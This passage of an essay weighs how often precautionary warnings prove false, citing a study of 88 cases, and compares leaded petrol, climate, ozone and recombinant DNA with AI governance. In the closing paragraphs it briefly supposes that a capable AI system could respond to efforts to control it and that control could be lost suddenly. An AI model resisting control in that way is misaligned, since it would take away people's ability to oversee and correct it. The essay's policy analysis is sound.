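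False alarms can do serious harm. Fear of overpopulation helped justify India's sterilization campaign of the mid-1970s, in which officials sterilized millions of people, many of them under pressure or by force. The government had suspended civil liberties and censored the press, so critics could do little to stop the campaign until voters removed the government in 1977.

Hansen and Tickner (2013), in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, tried to find out how often governments regulate dangers that turn out not to exist. They collected 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. About a third turned out to be real risks, and in another third the evidence was still uncertain. Most of the rest were alarms that never led to regulation, or cases where a precaution against one risk created another. Only four met their definition of a false alarm:

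- In 1968, US regulators withdrew permission to sell irradiated bacon, and they remained reluctant to allow irradiated food.
- In 1971, the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a crop disease to return and destroy much of the harvest.
- In 1976, the US government tried to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
- In 1977, it required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people.

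Even these decisions may have been reasonable. The swine flu virus, which killed a soldier in New Jersey, resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. The government set aside $135 million for vaccines, and the 1957 flu epidemic had cost the country about $7 billion. If the vaccines could have prevented all the losses from a similar epidemic, a 2% chance of one would have justified the expense (0.135 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.02). But the program also caused some deaths. Hansen and Tickner note that an expert committee never properly discussed one member's suggestion to make the vaccine and store it until the danger was clearer.

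Four false alarms in 88 cases is about 5%, and Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. The figure depends heavily on their definition of a false alarm, which requires that a government acted and that scientists later became highly confident the risk did not exist. Ehrlich's prediction of famine would not count unless it had led to regulation. If every uncertain case turned out to be harmless, the share of false alarms would rise to about 38%. One uncertain case concerned mobile phones, and in 2024 a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found that they probably do not cause brain cancer. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

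### Why famous cases mislead

Their study appeared in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a collection of case studies that mostly describe ignored warnings about real dangers. All the cases in the first volume, from 2001, were of this kind. The editors had asked industry for examples of needless precautions but received none they considered suitable.

Such a collection can show how people ignore warnings, but not how often they do. Suppose experts issue 100 warnings, of which 20 are correct, and governments heed half of the correct warnings and half of the mistaken ones. Governments then ignore ten correct warnings, and disasters follow. If historians remember nine of those ten warnings but only one in ten of the other 90, they will remember 18 in all. Half of the 18 will be correct warnings that governments ignored, although such warnings made up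 only 10% of the original 100. Of the ten correct warnings historians remember, governments will have ignored nine, although they ignored only half of all correct warnings.

Successful warnings are easy to forget because the disaster never happens. In 1970 and 1971, scientists warned that fleets of supersonic airliners would damage the ozone layer. Andersen and colleagues believe such warnings helped persuade the United States to abandon its plans, though cost and noise also counted against the aircraft.

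The four main cases here are also famous, and were chosen to include two failures and two successes, so they cannot show what share of warnings people heed. They can suggest which conditions make people more likely to heed a warning.

### How AI compares

The table compares conditions when people were deciding whether to act. The entries are rough judgments.

| | Leaded petrol | Climate change | Ozone | Recombinant DNA | AI |
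|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Visible harm** | Workers' deaths, but little visible harm to the public | Slow and easy to dispute at first | None until the ozone hole | None | Some incidents, no catastrophe |
| **Producers** | Very few | Thousands of companies | A few dozen | Mostly publicly funded laboratories | A few at the frontier, many behind them |
| **Substitutes** | Alcohol blends | Expensive for decades | Available for many uses | Safer versions of the experiments | Less capable AI or human labor |
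| **Cost of acting** | Moderate | Very high | Moderate | Low | Very high |
| **Verification** | Easy to test fuel | Fairly good for fuel use | Good | Possible in funded laboratories | Difficult |

AI has one clear advantage over climate change because only a few companies build the most capable systems. Its substitutes and costs look much less favorable. A refrigerator with a different coolant still keeps food cold, but a company that forgoes a more capable model gives up what its customers pay for. Verification is also harder than it was for CFCs. Scientists can measure CFCs in the air, but no instrument can measure a secret model's capabilities from outside, and AI companies have not agreed on how to measure them.

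AI is hard to score on visible harm. The July 2026 attacks by AI agents drew wide attention, as the ozone hole did, but they do not show how likely a catastrophe is. The Montreal Protocol and Asilomar suggest that people can act without a disaster, and at Asilomar they acted without any visible harm.

The leaded petrol case is a reason not to rely too much on these conditions. It had few producers, a workable substitute and easy verification, yet it was among the slowest cases to resolve. The companies' control over research seems to have outweighed these advantages. AI companies also run much of the research on their own models. But unlike at Ethyl, many leaders and employees at these companies openly warn about the danger, as the biologists did in 1974, and Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators publish what they find.

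With only four cases and five conditions, many explanations would fit the results. The comparison with AI is also weak because CFCs and lead have a few known uses, whereas AI has so many that banning one would leave most of the others. A capable AI system might also respond to attempts to control it, which a chemical cannot do.

Governments may also have less time to correct a weak first agreement on AI. They could start with modest limits on CFCs and strengthen them over decades because the damage built up slowly and the ozone layer can recover. The same approach could work for AI harms that grow gradually, such as the loss of people's influence over governments, if people notice them while they can still act. It would not work for a sudden and permanent loss of control. If an AI treaty came 13 years after a warning, as the Montreal Protocol did, it would arrive in 2029 based on Amodei and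 colleagues' 2016 list of accidents, or in 2039 based on Amodei's September 2026 call for a slower pace.
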